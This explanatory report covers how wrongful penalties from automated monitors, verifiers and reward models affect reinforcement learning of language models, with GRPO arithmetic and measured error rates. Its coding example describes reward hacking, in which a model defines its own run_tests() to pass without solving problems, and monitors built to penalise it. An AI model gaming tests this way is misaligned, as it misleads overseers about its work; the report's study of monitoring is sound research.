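# False-positive penalties from automated monitors used to train AI models

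## What is a false-positive penalty, and how does it reach a model in training?

A false-positive penalty is the reward that a language model loses in training when an automatic monitor flags an acceptable output as bad. This happens in reinforcement learning, where a model produces outputs, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. There are far too many outputs for people to read. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a figure of over 100 million for four weeks of training one model. Developers therefore leave the scoring to programs and other models. These graders make mistakes, and the algorithm uses mistaken scores in the same way as correct ones.

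### A correct program that loses its reward

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems from the LeetCode website. A program earned 3.0 points for passing all the tests and 0.5 for compiling. Each problem statement mentioned that a function named run_tests() would evaluate the answer. The researchers had left a flaw in this grading. If the model's program contained its own run_tests(), that version replaced the real one, and the program could pass without solving the problem. Earning reward through such a flaw instead of doing the intended task is called reward hacking. To deter it, the researchers added a monitor that subtracted 3.0 points whenever it classed a program as a hack.

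Now suppose the model writes a program that solves the problem and also includes a harmless run_tests() function, as programmers often put a few tests beside their code. *SimHack* (2026), a study of the same kind of loophole, counts a program as correct if it passes the real tests and its run_tests() is either absent or harmless. But the program resembles a cheat. If the monitor flags it, the program receives a false-positive penalty of 3.0 points, because its reward drops from 3.5 to 0.5, the reward for a program that compiles but then fails.

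*Steering RL Training* (2025), an earlier post by the same researchers, reports that models trained with the loophole open wrote such programs, containing both a correct answer and the model's own test function, in 14% of cases.

### The training loop

Researchers call the model being trained the "policy" and each output it produces during training a "rollout". *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) breaks one round of training into four steps: sample several rollouts for the same prompt, score each one, compare the scores within the group, and update the policy. Wong and colleagues used 256 rollouts for every update, 16 for each of 16 prompts.

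The grader can be a verifier, a reward model or a monitor, and one training run can combine several of these. A verifier accepts or rejects an answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, distinguishes checkers that compare a final answer with a reference, checkers that run the output (a program against its tests, say), and language models that judge a response against a reference. A reward model is a network trained on people's comparisons of outputs to give new outputs a numerical score. A monitor looks for something bad, such as cheating or harmful content. It may be a classifier that reads the text, a judge model with written instructions, or an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal numerical state. The LeetCode case used the tests as the verifier and a monitor as well. Reflection AI used a similar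 arrangement for its Beam model, in which a judge model inspected submissions that had passed the tests and those it classed as hacks got zero reward.

The comparison step is where a false alarm starts to do its work. A common algorithm for it is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which, as *OR Else* (2026) notes, first appeared in the DeepSeekMath paper. It turns the reward r of rollout i into an advantage:

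Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

Here m is the mean of the group's rewards and s is their standard deviation. Implementations add a tiny constant to s to avoid dividing by zero. The advantage is positive if the rollout scored above the group's mean, and the update makes rollouts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

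For example, a group of 16 programs might contain four that are correct and earn 3.5 points each, and twelve that compile but fail and earn 0.5 each. The mean reward is 1.25 and the standard deviation is about 1.30. The monitor wrongly flags one of the correct programs. Developers can respond to a flag with a penalty, which subtracts reward, or with screening, which drops the rollout from the update. The resulting advantages are as follows.

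| Rollout | No flag | Flag with penalty | Flag with screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct program that the monitor flags | +1.73 | −0.48 | no update |
| The other three correct programs | +1.73 | +2.08 | +2.00 |
| The twelve failing programs | −0.58 | −0.48 | −0.50 |

The penalty makes training discourage a correct solution that it would otherwise have strongly reinforced, and discourage it as strongly as programs that fail. It also changes the advantages of the other fifteen rollouts by moving the group mean. Screening removes one useful example but does not train the policy against the correct solution. In Wong and colleagues' version, a screened rollout is excluded from both the group's mean and its standard deviation.

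Honest attempts that fail can receive even lower rewards when wrongly flagged. The monitor in this case looks for cheating, so it should not flag a program that tries to solve the problem and fails. If it does, the program's reward is 0.5 minus 3.0, or −2.5, and its advantage in the group above would be about −2.25. The untrained model solved only about 20% of these problems, so a monitor that wrongly flagged failed and correct programs at the same rate would at first penalise many more honest failures than correct programs.

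GRPO assigns one advantage to the whole rollout and applies it to every token (a word or piece of a word). *Steering RL Training* gives this as the likely reason why inaccurate penalties hurt coding ability, since part of the penalty applies to harmless parts of the solution. In the example above, the update lowers the probability of both the harmless test function and the algorithm that solved the problem. Many training objectives also contain a KL penalty, a term that keeps the policy close to its starting model. It limits how far the scores can move the policy, whether or not they are accurate.

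Many monitors produce a score rather than a yes-or-no verdict, and the developer picks a threshold above which the score counts as a flag. Wong and colleagues also tried a progressive penalty, proportional to the monitor's score. With that design, even an output that looks only slightly suspicious loses a little reward, so the size of a false-positive penalty varies with the score.

### Four outcomes and two vocabularies

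When a grader gives a yes-or-no verdict, there are four possible outcomes, which two bodies of research have named in opposite ways. People who build monitors use "positive" to mean that an output was flagged as bad, while people who build verifiers use it to mean that an output was accepted as good.

| Outcome | The output is | The grader | Name in work on monitors | Name in work on verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
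| Hit | bad | flags it | true positive | true negative |
| Miss | bad | passes it | false negative | false positive |
| False alarm | acceptable | flags it | false positive | false negative |
| Correct pass | acceptable | passes it | true negative | true positive |

This clash in terminology can mislead readers. Gupta and Joshi report that false positives cause collapse in training, while false negatives mostly reduce the learning signal. Their false positives are bad answers that a verifier accepts, but someone who knows the term from work on monitors would conclude that wrongful penalties are the dangerous error. From here on, this report uses "false alarm" and "miss", which mean the same thing for both kinds of grader.

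The hit rate of such a grader, h, is the share of bad outputs that it flags, and its false-alarm rate, f, is the share of acceptable outputs that it flags. Youden's J, which is h − f, measures how well the grader distinguishes bad outputs from acceptable ones. J is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for a grader whose verdicts are unrelated to whether outputs are bad, and negative for a grader that flags acceptable outputs at a higher rate than bad ones.

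J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, is the same whether a system is described as a monitor or a verifier. For a monitor, J is h − f. For a verifier, the true-positive rate is the share of good outputs that pass, 1 − f, and the false-positive rate is the share of bad outputs that pass, 1 − h. Subtracting gives (1 − f) − (1 − h), which is also h − f. With a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, J is 0.85 either way. Results about J in work on verifiers therefore apply to monitors without any change of sign. One such result is Rad and colleagues' finding that the sign of J determines whether training with random errors improves a model or ruins it.

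The translation requires that both graders measure the same property. If an honest program fails its tests, the test suite correctly rejects it, but a monitor for cheating that flags the same program has produced a false positive.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Most flags can be wrong even when the false-alarm rate is low, because acceptable outputs may vastly outnumber bad ones. Suppose that 1% of rollouts are bad and that the monitor has the rates just given, h = 90% and f = 5%. Out of 10,000 rollouts, 100 are bad, and the monitor flags 90 of them. The other 9,900 are acceptable, and it flags 495 of those. That makes 585 flags, or 5.85% of all rollouts. Only 90 of them are right, so the precision of the flags, meaning the share of flagged outputs that are bad, is about 15%.

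In general, if b is the share of rollouts that are bad,

precision = h·b / (h·b + f·(1 − b))

and precision falls as b falls. With these rates, half of the flags are wrong once bad rollouts make up about 5.3% of the total. *Steering RL Training* supplies two realistic values of b. Before training, Qwen3-4B hacked the tests or tried to in only 0.09% of its answers. After training with the loophole open and no monitor, it hacked them in about 79%. The table puts both values through the same imaginary monitor.

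| Share of rollouts that are bad | Share that the monitor flags | Precision of flags |
|---|---|---|
| 79% | 72% | 98.5% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 66.7% |
| 1% | 5.85% | 15.4% |
| 0.09% | 5.08% | 1.6% |

If the penalty works, the policy moves down this table during training. The hits disappear along with the bad behaviour, but the false alarms stay at about 5% of all rollouts. By the last row, more than 98% of penalties land on acceptable outputs. At 3.0 points per flag, false alarms reduce the policy's reward by an average of about 0.15 points per rollout for as long as training continues. If a developer starts monitoring before the model has found the loophole, the policy starts at the bottom of the table and may stay there.

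The table holds h and f fixed, which favors the monitor. Wong and colleagues set the threshold of their coding probe to give 5% false alarms on one set of data, but it gave 9.6% on outputs from the coding environment. People who look for reward hacking in practice also encounter low precision. *FrogNano* (2026), a report on a small coding agent, includes the instructions for a judge model that reviews evaluation runs after simple rules have marked them as suspicious, and these warn that "Most candidates are false positives." A wrong flag from this judge distorts an evaluation statistic, but the same mistake in training would change the model.

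A monitor with 2% precision can still deter cheating. A bad rollout has a 90% chance of a penalty and an acceptable one has a 5% chance, so cheating remains the worse choice. J, the difference between those two rates, stays at 0.85 however rare cheating becomes. Precision is the share of penalties that fall on bad rollouts. Whether the penalties on acceptable outputs do lasting damage depends on which outputs they hit, and neither precision nor J measures that.

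### Random and systematic errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the distinction between random and systematic errors. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the output is really good or bad, and systematic if it also depends on something else about the prompt or output, such as a format, a keyword or a language. Wong and colleagues deliberately produced random errors by flipping some of the true labels by chance. Real graders seldom err at random. For example, a checker that compares strings and rejects "0.5" because the reference answer is "1/2" will do so every time.

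Random and systematic false alarms can produce the same false-alarm rate. Suppose two monitors each flag 5% of acceptable programs, so a validation report gives both the same f. One flags programs at random, and the other flags every program that contains a harmless test function. The policy can't avoid the random flags, but it can easily stop writing test functions. If it does, the second monitor's false-alarm rate falls to zero, and its record looks perfect even though it has changed the model's habits for no good reason. Egashira and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, random error rates stay constant through training, while systematic ones can drift as the policy learns to trigger or avoid the errors.

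Some systematic errors depend only on the prompt, which the policy does not control. Suppose a monitor flags everything the model writes about some medical topic. If each flag subtracts the same amount from the reward, the group's mean reward drops by that amount too, and the advantages do not change. If each flag sets the reward to zero, all the rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. But if even one rollout is not flagged, for instance because it declines to answer, it gains reward relative to the others in its group, and the update makes declining more likely.

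### When the rule is at fault

A grader can also punish acceptable work by correctly applying a rule that is wrong. For example, *Steering RL Training* defined a hack as a program that failed the real tests and passed its own, but gave its judge model broader instructions. Those instructions classed a response as reward hacking if, for instance, its evaluation function only printed results instead of checking them. A correct program with such a function is not a hack by the paper's definition, but a judge following the instructions would flag it. On held-out examples, the judge was 67% accurate at identifying hacks and 84% accurate at identifying hacks and attempted hacks together, as one would expect if part of its apparent error came from the instructions.

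Test suites have the same weakness. A hidden test may require behaviour that is not in the problem statement, and it will then fail a reasonable program even though the software running the test works correctly. Reflection AI also had its judge check whether the hidden tests relied on assumptions that the task did not support.

A rule can also be bad because it weights scores badly. In another of Wong and colleagues' experiments, the model wrote short biographies, and separate graders scored the amount of detail, the share of claims that were true and the quality of the writing. Doubling the weight on detail made the model pad its biographies with invented facts. Padded biographies would get a higher total score even if the graders counted and checked every claim correctly.

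A lost reward has the same effect on the policy whether the monitor misapplied its rule or the rule itself was bad, but the developer needs to know which, because the two faults need different fixes. Gupta and Joshi, who make this distinction for graders that score answers against a written rubric, note that a better grader fixes only the grader's own errors. If the rule is bad, a more accurate grader will enforce it more consistently. A developer can tell which fault is present by asking a careful person to apply the written rule to a sample of the disputed outputs. If that person flags them too, the rule needs rewriting.

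## How often do automatic graders mark down acceptable outputs?

A good mathematics verifier rejects about 5% of correct answers to standard problems, while a simple verifier rejects 65% of correct answers to general science questions. Most such measurements cover verifiers because researchers can tell which rejections were mistakes when a problem has a known answer. To measure how often a monitor for cheating or harm wrongly flags outputs, someone must first decide case by case which outputs were acceptable.

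### Rule checkers

A rule checker extracts the final answer from a response and applies hand-written rules to decide whether it matches a reference answer. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used rule checkers on problems from four mathematics training sets and one general science set. It used GPT-4o to label which answers actually matched the reference, and these labels agreed closely with human annotators' labels on 1,000 examples. The table converts the paper's results for answers by one strong model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, into false-alarm rates.

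| Problem set | VERL checker | Qwen-Math checker | Hugging Face checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 8% | 5% | 5% |
| DeepScaleR | 14% | 6% | 6% |
| ORZ-Math | 11% | 6% | 5% |
| Skywork-OR1 | 22% | 14% | 12% |
| WebInstruct-Verified (general science) | 65% | 42% | 53% |

The same checkers rarely accept a wrong answer. Of the answers they accepted, about 99% or more were correct in mathematics and at least 98% were correct in science.

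Both facts arise because a rule checker accepts only the equivalences that somebody has written a rule for. The answers it accepts are therefore nearly always right, but it rejects correct answers in forms nobody anticipated. The VERL checker mostly compares text character by character. The other two can interpret LaTeX, the usual notation for typing formulas, and they do better on every set. But even they can reject "45°" when the reference answer is π/4.

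Huang and colleagues also found that the Hugging Face checker rejected correct answers from stronger models more often than those from weaker ones. Their explanation is that only the stronger models can solve some complex problems, and the answers to those problems are harder to match by rule. If the same holds within a training run, a checker's false-alarm rate will rise as the model improves.

In a much larger audit, *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model answered each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times. A checker called Prime Verifier rejected 226,000 answers that were in the required format. Two other language models re-examined these, and both judged 87,000 of them correct, which the researchers counted as false alarms. That is 38.5% of the rejections, not of all correct answers. A manual review of 200 of the false alarms confirmed all but one.

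The 38.5% figure is a share of the rejected responses, although the paper's abstract describes it as a share of all the model's responses. The precision of the flags was therefore 61.5%. The false-alarm rate was much lower than 38.5%, because the checker accepted most answers. If it accepted nearly all of the remaining 774,000 or so answers, and nearly all of those were correct, it wrongly rejected about 10% of the correct answers, which is in line with the mathematics rows of the table. The rate would be somewhat higher if many of the remaining answers were in the wrong format.

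Xu and colleagues sorted the false alarms by cause. The most common was ordinary language in the answer or the reference. For example, a model wrote "odd" when the reference was "Any odd number of participants". The next most common was formatting, such as a missing space or degree sign, followed by notation, such as k < −5 versus the interval (−∞, −5). Some of their examples are matters of judgement, such as counting 1.3% as equivalent to 1.27%, which a strict examiner might not accept, so part of the 38.5% depends on how strict the standard is.

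*Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes an audit that rewrote reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, so any rejection was certainly a mistake. A full stop or line break at the end of an answer caused most of the errors. According to Gupta and Joshi, four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites. These percentages come from artificial test cases, so they don't estimate the false-alarm rate on a model's own answers, but they show how much the results depend on settings that a developer may never have examined. Such checkers seldom accept wrong answers, but one in the audit allowed an error proportional to the size of the number, so it accepted every answer that was off by one once the reference reached 10,000.

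A checker can also fail before it compares anything, by extracting the wrong part of the response. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which the extraction method alone moved scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points. The reference may also be incomplete. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a valid answer to a short factual question can fail an exact match because nobody listed it as acceptable. In one study in the survey, researchers collected a model's answers that had been marked wrong, to use as bad training labels, but 16.4% of them were correct and had been marked wrong because of incomplete references or faulty matching.

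### Reward models, tests and judges

Other graders do not all err in the same direction. Gupta and Joshi compiled the rates below from several studies that used different data, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Grader | Material | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checker | MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% |
| Judge model | MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% |
| Reward model (AceMath-7B-RM) | Mathematics, with artificially corrupted wrong answers | 39.2% | 2.0% |
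| Weak judge with a rubric | Medical answers | 6.8% | 10.3% |
| Weak judge with a rubric | Science answers | 4.4% | 19.8% |

Judge models usually make more errors by accepting bad answers than by rejecting good ones. But replacing a rule checker with a judge does not necessarily reduce false alarms. On MATH-500, the judge made more errors of both kinds than the rule checker, and its J was about 0.50, against 0.90 for the rule checker.

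The reward model was strongly biased towards rejecting answers, probably because of a high threshold for counting an answer as correct. A high threshold excludes nearly all wrong answers but also many right ones. Lowering it on the same model would reject fewer right answers but accept more wrong ones.

Tests of programs can accept faulty programs or reject correct ones, and which error is more common depends on who wrote the tests. Tests that people write for coding benchmarks mostly err by accepting faulty programs, because no test covers the fault. When language models wrote extra tests to close such gaps, 61.9% of those tests were defective and rejected even the reference solution. If a test writer guesses at behaviour that the task never specified, the test will fail correct programs that behave differently, and in training it would penalise them.

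### False alarms gather on hard problems

A grader's average rate of rejecting correct answers can hide large differences between easy and hard problems. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, then judge one another's solutions without an answer key. They defined a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it, with 64 attempts each. When GPT-4o was the judge, it rejected 49.0% of the correct responses to the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. The share of wrong responses it caught did not rise or fall steadily with difficulty.

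Without an answer key, a judge tends to solve the problem itself and compare the response with its own solution. On hard problems that solution is often wrong, so the judge rejects correct responses that differ from it. This kind of mistake appeared in 39.1% of GPT-4o's false alarms on hard problems, so it doesn't explain most of them.

Suppose two of 16 training rollouts on a hard problem are correct, and the reward is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. With perfect grading, each correct rollout gets an advantage of +2.65. If the judge rejects one of them, that rollout's advantage falls to −0.26, the same as for the wrong answers, and the other's rises to +3.87. If the two used different methods, the update then favours the one the judge could follow. If the judge rejects both and accepts nothing else, all the rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from the problem.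 At a false-alarm rate of 49%, the judge rejects both about 24% of the time if its errors are independent, and 49% if they always coincide. They probably coincide often, because a judge that has reached the wrong answer will tend to reject every correct one.

Misses make this worse. If the judge accepts only 10% of wrong answers, the 14 wrong rollouts produce 1.4 acceptances on average, while the two correct ones produce 1.02, so most of the reward on this problem goes to wrong answers even though J is still 0.41. On an easy problem with 14 correct rollouts and a false-alarm rate of 0.6%, almost all the reward goes to the correct ones. Training with such a judge would therefore strengthen what the policy can already do and give it poor or misleading feedback on problems it is only beginning to solve.

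Zhou and colleagues measured their judges outside training, so this consequence is an inference. A judge with an answer key has less need to solve the problem, so its errors may be less concentrated on hard problems. But the rule checkers above have a key, and they also did worst on the more challenging mathematics set, Skywork-OR1.

### What false alarms cost in training

Xu and colleagues trained two seven-billion-parameter models using GRPO, with eight rollouts per problem and Prime Verifier as the grader, then had larger models recheck the verdicts. On average, Prime Verifier had marked about 20% of all rollouts wrong when the larger models judged them correct. Early in training, Prime Verifier found no correct rollout for 50% of the problems, while the larger models found none for 35%. So for about 15% of the problems, the policy had produced a correct answer but learned nothing from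 it.

The researchers then tested TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that re-examines only the answers Prime Verifier rejects and restores the reward if it judges them correct. They trained TinyV on 159,000 labelled examples, half of them correct answers. They then trained each seven-billion-parameter model on 5,000 difficult problems, once with Prime Verifier alone and once with TinyV added. The table gives the final accuracy in per cent.

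| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, rule checker | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rule checker | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.64 | 68.68 | 62.65 | 69.08 |
| MATH | 72.40 | 73.40 | 79.80 | 80.80 |
| AMC | 44.58 | 43.37 | 48.19 | 53.01 |
| Olympiad | 31.65 | 32.40 | 38.04 | 37.00 |
| Average | 51.82 | 54.46 | 57.17 | 59.97 |

TinyV added 6% to the time per training step and raised the two models' average scores by 2.6 and 2.8 points. Most of that gain came from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions that the researchers chose because Prime Verifier had wrongly rejected answers to them. On the other three tests, the average gain was 0.2 points for the first model and 1.6 for the second. The researchers had also picked training problems that produced false alarms, so false alarms would probably do less harm with a typical training set. However, the gains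 on the three other tests may be understated, because the researchers graded them with Prime Verifier, which may have marked down correct answers in forms that only TinyV had rewarded. The paper does not give TinyV's rate of misses.

Huang and colleagues obtained a gain of similar size with a different second checker, which raised a model's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3 and added 25.7% to training time. On the science problems, where the rule checker rejected 53% of correct answers, another second checker raised the score on a graduate-level science test from 41.4 to 45.0. Accepting bad answers did more harm in these experiments than rejecting good ones. When the model learned to produce bad answers that a third such checker accepted, its score ended at 35.9, slightly below the untrained model's 36.4.

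Developers can also avoid false alarms by training only on problems whose answers are easy to check. Xu and colleagues tried this with 5,000 such problems. The models scored 53.01% and 55.82% on HardVerify-Math, below the models trained on harder-to-check problems with the false alarms left in. The two sets of problems also differ in other ways, so checkability may not be the only cause of the lower scores.

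### Answers that run out of room

Some false alarms result from the scoring rule itself. Developers limit the length of responses to save computing time, and the checker marks a response as wrong if it is cut off before giving an answer. *DAPO* (2025), a report on a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, points out that this penalises sound reasoning merely for being long. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) adds that this happens especially in the early stages of training.

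*DAPO* first tried screening out the cut-off responses, and the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 30% to 36%. Another change raised the score to 38%, and adding a graduated penalty then raised it to 41%. Under this penalty, a response loses nothing up to 16,384 tokens. Beyond that, the deduction grows in proportion to the excess, reaching a full point at the limit of 20,480 tokens.

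Screening has a cost of its own here, because the policy can control whether it finishes. Suppose an unfinished response earns nothing. The average reward is then

average reward = (share of responses finished) × (average reward of finished responses)

and screening trains the policy only on the last factor. A policy that finishes 90% of its responses and gets half of those right solves 45% of problems. One that finishes 10% and gets 80% of those right solves only 8%, but looks better under screening. *EasyPPO* (2026) reports an actual case with PPO, a training algorithm that uses a second network, the critic, to predict rewards. When the researchers excluded cut-off responses from the training of both networks, the share of responses cut off approached 100%. Finished responses improved, while the overall reward stayed low. In another setting, *VL Norm* (2025) found that neither screening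 nor a graduated penalty helped, and that screening produced the longest responses.

The length of the limit seems to explain much of the disagreement. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compared screening with a penalty at successive limits. Screening helped when the limit was short, made almost no difference at 24,000 tokens and did worse than the penalty at 32,000. With a short limit, many cut-off responses are good ones that needed more tokens. A response that is still unfinished after 32,000 tokens is more likely to have gone wrong, so penalising it is closer to correct.

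### "I don't know" scored as a wrong answer

Most graders also give an honest "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows why this encourages models to invent answers. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with probability p of being correct earns p points on average, while abstaining earns none. Guessing therefore scores higher on average whenever p is above zero. This is still true if errors and abstentions both score −1, as in *DAPO*, which gave −1 to everything that did not match the reference.

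If one of 16 rollouts makes a lucky guess and the other 15 abstain, GRPO trains the model with an advantage of +3.87 for the guess and −0.26 for each abstention.

The fault lies more in the scoring rule, which gives no credit for abstaining, than in the classifier. A grader that identified correct answers without error would give the same rewards. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined used this rule. These benchmarks test finished models, but developers use the same kind of scoring as a reward in training.

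Their remedy is to choose a confidence level t, state it in the question and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, while "I don't know" still earns 0. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by the positive number 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, or p − t, so answering beats abstaining exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 (the paper prints 2, which does not fit its formula), and 9 for t = 0.9.

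This repair makes the classifier's errors more harmful. Suppose the grader also rejects a share f of correct answers at random and never accepts a wrong one. An answer then earns its point with probability p(1 − f) instead of p, so answering is worthwhile only if p(1 − f) > t. With t = 0.9 and f = 5%, the model needs to be almost 95% sure. With f = 12%, the Hugging Face checker's rate on Skywork-OR1, p(1 − f) cannot exceed 0.88, so the model does best to say "I don't know" even when it is certain of its answer.

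## What do random errors do to learning?

Random errors slow learning, but a model can still learn from a grader that is often wrong, provided the grader flags bad outputs at a higher rate than acceptable ones. Researchers disagree about whether such errors also lower the model's final accuracy. Much of that disagreement comes from differences in how they set up training.

### How J enters the update

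Suppose an output earns 1 point if the grader accepts it and 0 if the grader flags it. Under a perfect grader, good outputs earn 1 and bad outputs earn 0, so the gap between them is 1. With random errors, a good output earns the point with probability 1 − f and a bad output with probability 1 − h. The expected gap shrinks from 1 to h − f, which is J.

GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If p is the share of the policy's outputs that are bad, the grader accepts a share q = (1 − f) − Jp of them all, and the standard deviation is σ(p) = √(q(1 − q)). Rad and colleagues show that the average advantage of good outputs exceeds that of bad ones by J/σ(p).

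To find how p changes, they consider a single prompt and track the log-odds of a bad answer, log(p/(1 − p)). The average update lowers these log-odds in proportion to p(1 − p) · J/σ(p). A small change in the log-odds changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Multiplying the two gives

dp/dt = −(ηJ/σ(p)) · p²(1 − p)²

Here t is training time and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The factor p²(1 − p)² is zero when all outputs are good or all are bad, because the algorithm then has nothing to compare. So a model that never solves a problem cannot learn to solve it this way, no matter how accurate the grader is.

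J is the only quantity in the equation that can be negative, so its sign sets the direction of learning. If J is above zero, p falls towards 0 and the model improves. If J is zero, p has no tendency to rise or fall, although it can still drift by chance. If J is below zero, p rises towards 1 and the model gets worse.

Rad and colleagues extend the equation to problems with several correct methods. The method the model favoured at the start gradually replaces the others, even when grading is perfect. Random errors change how fast this happens but do not favour one correct method over another, as systematic errors can.

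### How much slower?

Rad and colleagues' rule of thumb is that halving J doubles the training time. The exact factor also depends on σ(p), which varies with the kind of error that dominates and how good the model already is. The table gives numerical solutions of their equation for three imaginary graders, as multiples of the training time a perfect grader would need.

| Grader | J | Bad outputs fall from 90% to 50% | Bad outputs fall from 50% to 10% |
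|---|---|---|---|
| h = 90%, f = 5% | 0.85 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| h = 100%, f = 70% (only false alarms) | 0.30 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| h = 30%, f = 0% (only misses) | 0.30 | 3.5 | 2.0 |

The grader with J = 0.85 adds little extra time. The two graders with J = 0.30 add the same total time as each other, but at different stages. Misses do more harm while most outputs are bad, because there are many chances for a miss and few for a false alarm. Once most outputs are good, false alarms do more harm.

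False alarms also slow learning late in training. Without them, p eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², so halving the remaining bad outputs requires multiplying total training by about 1.4. With any fixed rate of false alarms, p shrinks in proportion to 1/t, so each halving requires doubling total training.

### One false alarm among sixteen

The equation describes an average over many rollouts, but a single false alarm can greatly affect one update, most of all where the model had nothing to learn.

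Take a group of 16 acceptable rollouts that all earn the same task reward. Under perfect grading, every advantage is zero and the policy does not change. Now the monitor wrongly flags one of them and subtracts c points. The group mean falls by c/16, so the flagged rollout lies 15c/16 below the mean and each of the others lies c/16 above it. The standard deviation is c√15/16. Dividing by it gives

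flagged rollout: −√15 ≈ −3.87

each other rollout: 1/√15 ≈ +0.26

The size of the penalty cancels out here because GRPO rescales the reward differences within a group. A deduction of 0.03 points produces practically the same advantages as one of 3.0 points. In the earlier group of four correct and twelve failing programs, the wrongly flagged program got an advantage of only −0.48 because the rewards already varied widely.

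*Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (2025) describes the same weakness, in which one mismatched reward dominates the advantages of a whole group.

With a false-alarm rate of 5%, about 56% of such groups contain at least one false alarm. If the errors are random, each acceptable rollout is equally likely to be wrongly penalized, so the resulting updates average out over many groups. Until they do, they move the policy in arbitrary directions, and they continue after the model reliably solves a problem. False alarms also make learning tail off more slowly, because they keep the standard deviation above zero when the true rewards no longer differ.

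### A test on code

Rad and colleagues tested their equation by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, with eight rollouts per problem. They ran the real tests, then flipped the verdicts at chosen rates. They did five runs at each setting, each lasting 1,410 steps (two passes through the data), without a KL penalty. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

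| J | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Final accuracy | Change from the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 points |
| 0.7 | 80% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 40% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

Learning changed direction at the point the equation predicts. The model still improved when the grader rejected 70% of correct programs, but it lost almost all its ability when the grader's J was only slightly below zero.

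At J = 0.3, the model did better with false alarms than with misses. The late-stage rates favour the grader without false alarms, although Rad and colleagues say they support this result. The early stage is a better explanation, since at least 79% of the model's answers were still wrong at the end of every run. At p = 0.87, the equation gives 52% of the clean learning speed with only false alarms and 23% with only misses. The actual runs made 40% and 23% of the clean gain. The close match for misses is partly luck, because the same calculation gives 52% at J = 0.7, where the run made 73% of the clean gain.

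An experiment on easier material found the opposite. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* describes training two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with controlled errors. False alarms lowered accuracy faster than misses did. Both results fit the equation if the GSM8K models already answered most problems correctly, because false alarms then do more harm than misses. False alarms probably matter more the more often a model succeeds, so a developer cannot assume they are always the milder error.

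### Does noise change the end point?

In Rad and colleagues' theory, errors change how fast the model learns but not where it ends up, as long as J is above zero. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that random errors lead to strictly lower final accuracy, however long training lasts. Both results can hold because they rest on different assumptions about the KL penalty.

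Rad and colleagues' equation contains only the reward, so any positive J, however small, pushes p downwards unopposed. A KL penalty opposes that push and grows stronger as the policy moves away from its starting model, so training settles where the two balance. Random errors weaken the reward's push but not the KL penalty, so the balance lies closer to the starting model. When Rad and colleagues add a KL penalty to their equation, they also get an end point that depends on J.

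El Mansouri and colleagues' result is simplest for Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. In Dr. GRPO, random errors multiply the average reward gradient by exactly J. This gives the same balance between the reward and the KL penalty as a perfect grader with a KL penalty 1/J times as strong. At J = 0.3, the errors in effect more than triple the KL penalty.

For ordinary GRPO, their formula for the end point is

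log-odds of a good answer = starting log-odds + J/(βσ)

where β is the weight of the KL penalty and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards at the end point. The proof shows that J/σ is smaller with errors than without them, so the final log-odds are lower too. How much lower depends heavily on β. The table applies the formula to a model that starts with 20% of its answers correct.

| Grader | Final accuracy, β = 1 | Final accuracy, β = 0.1 |
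|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 68% | about 100% |
| h = 90%, f = 5% | 59% | about 100% |
| h = 100%, f = 70% | 39% | 99.4% |
| h = 30%, f = 0% | 35% | about 100% |

With a strong KL penalty, random errors make the learner permanently worse rather than just slower. The theorem still holds with a weak penalty, but the drop in performance may be too small to notice. These figures come from an idealised model of a single prompt, so the contrast between the columns matters more than any one number.

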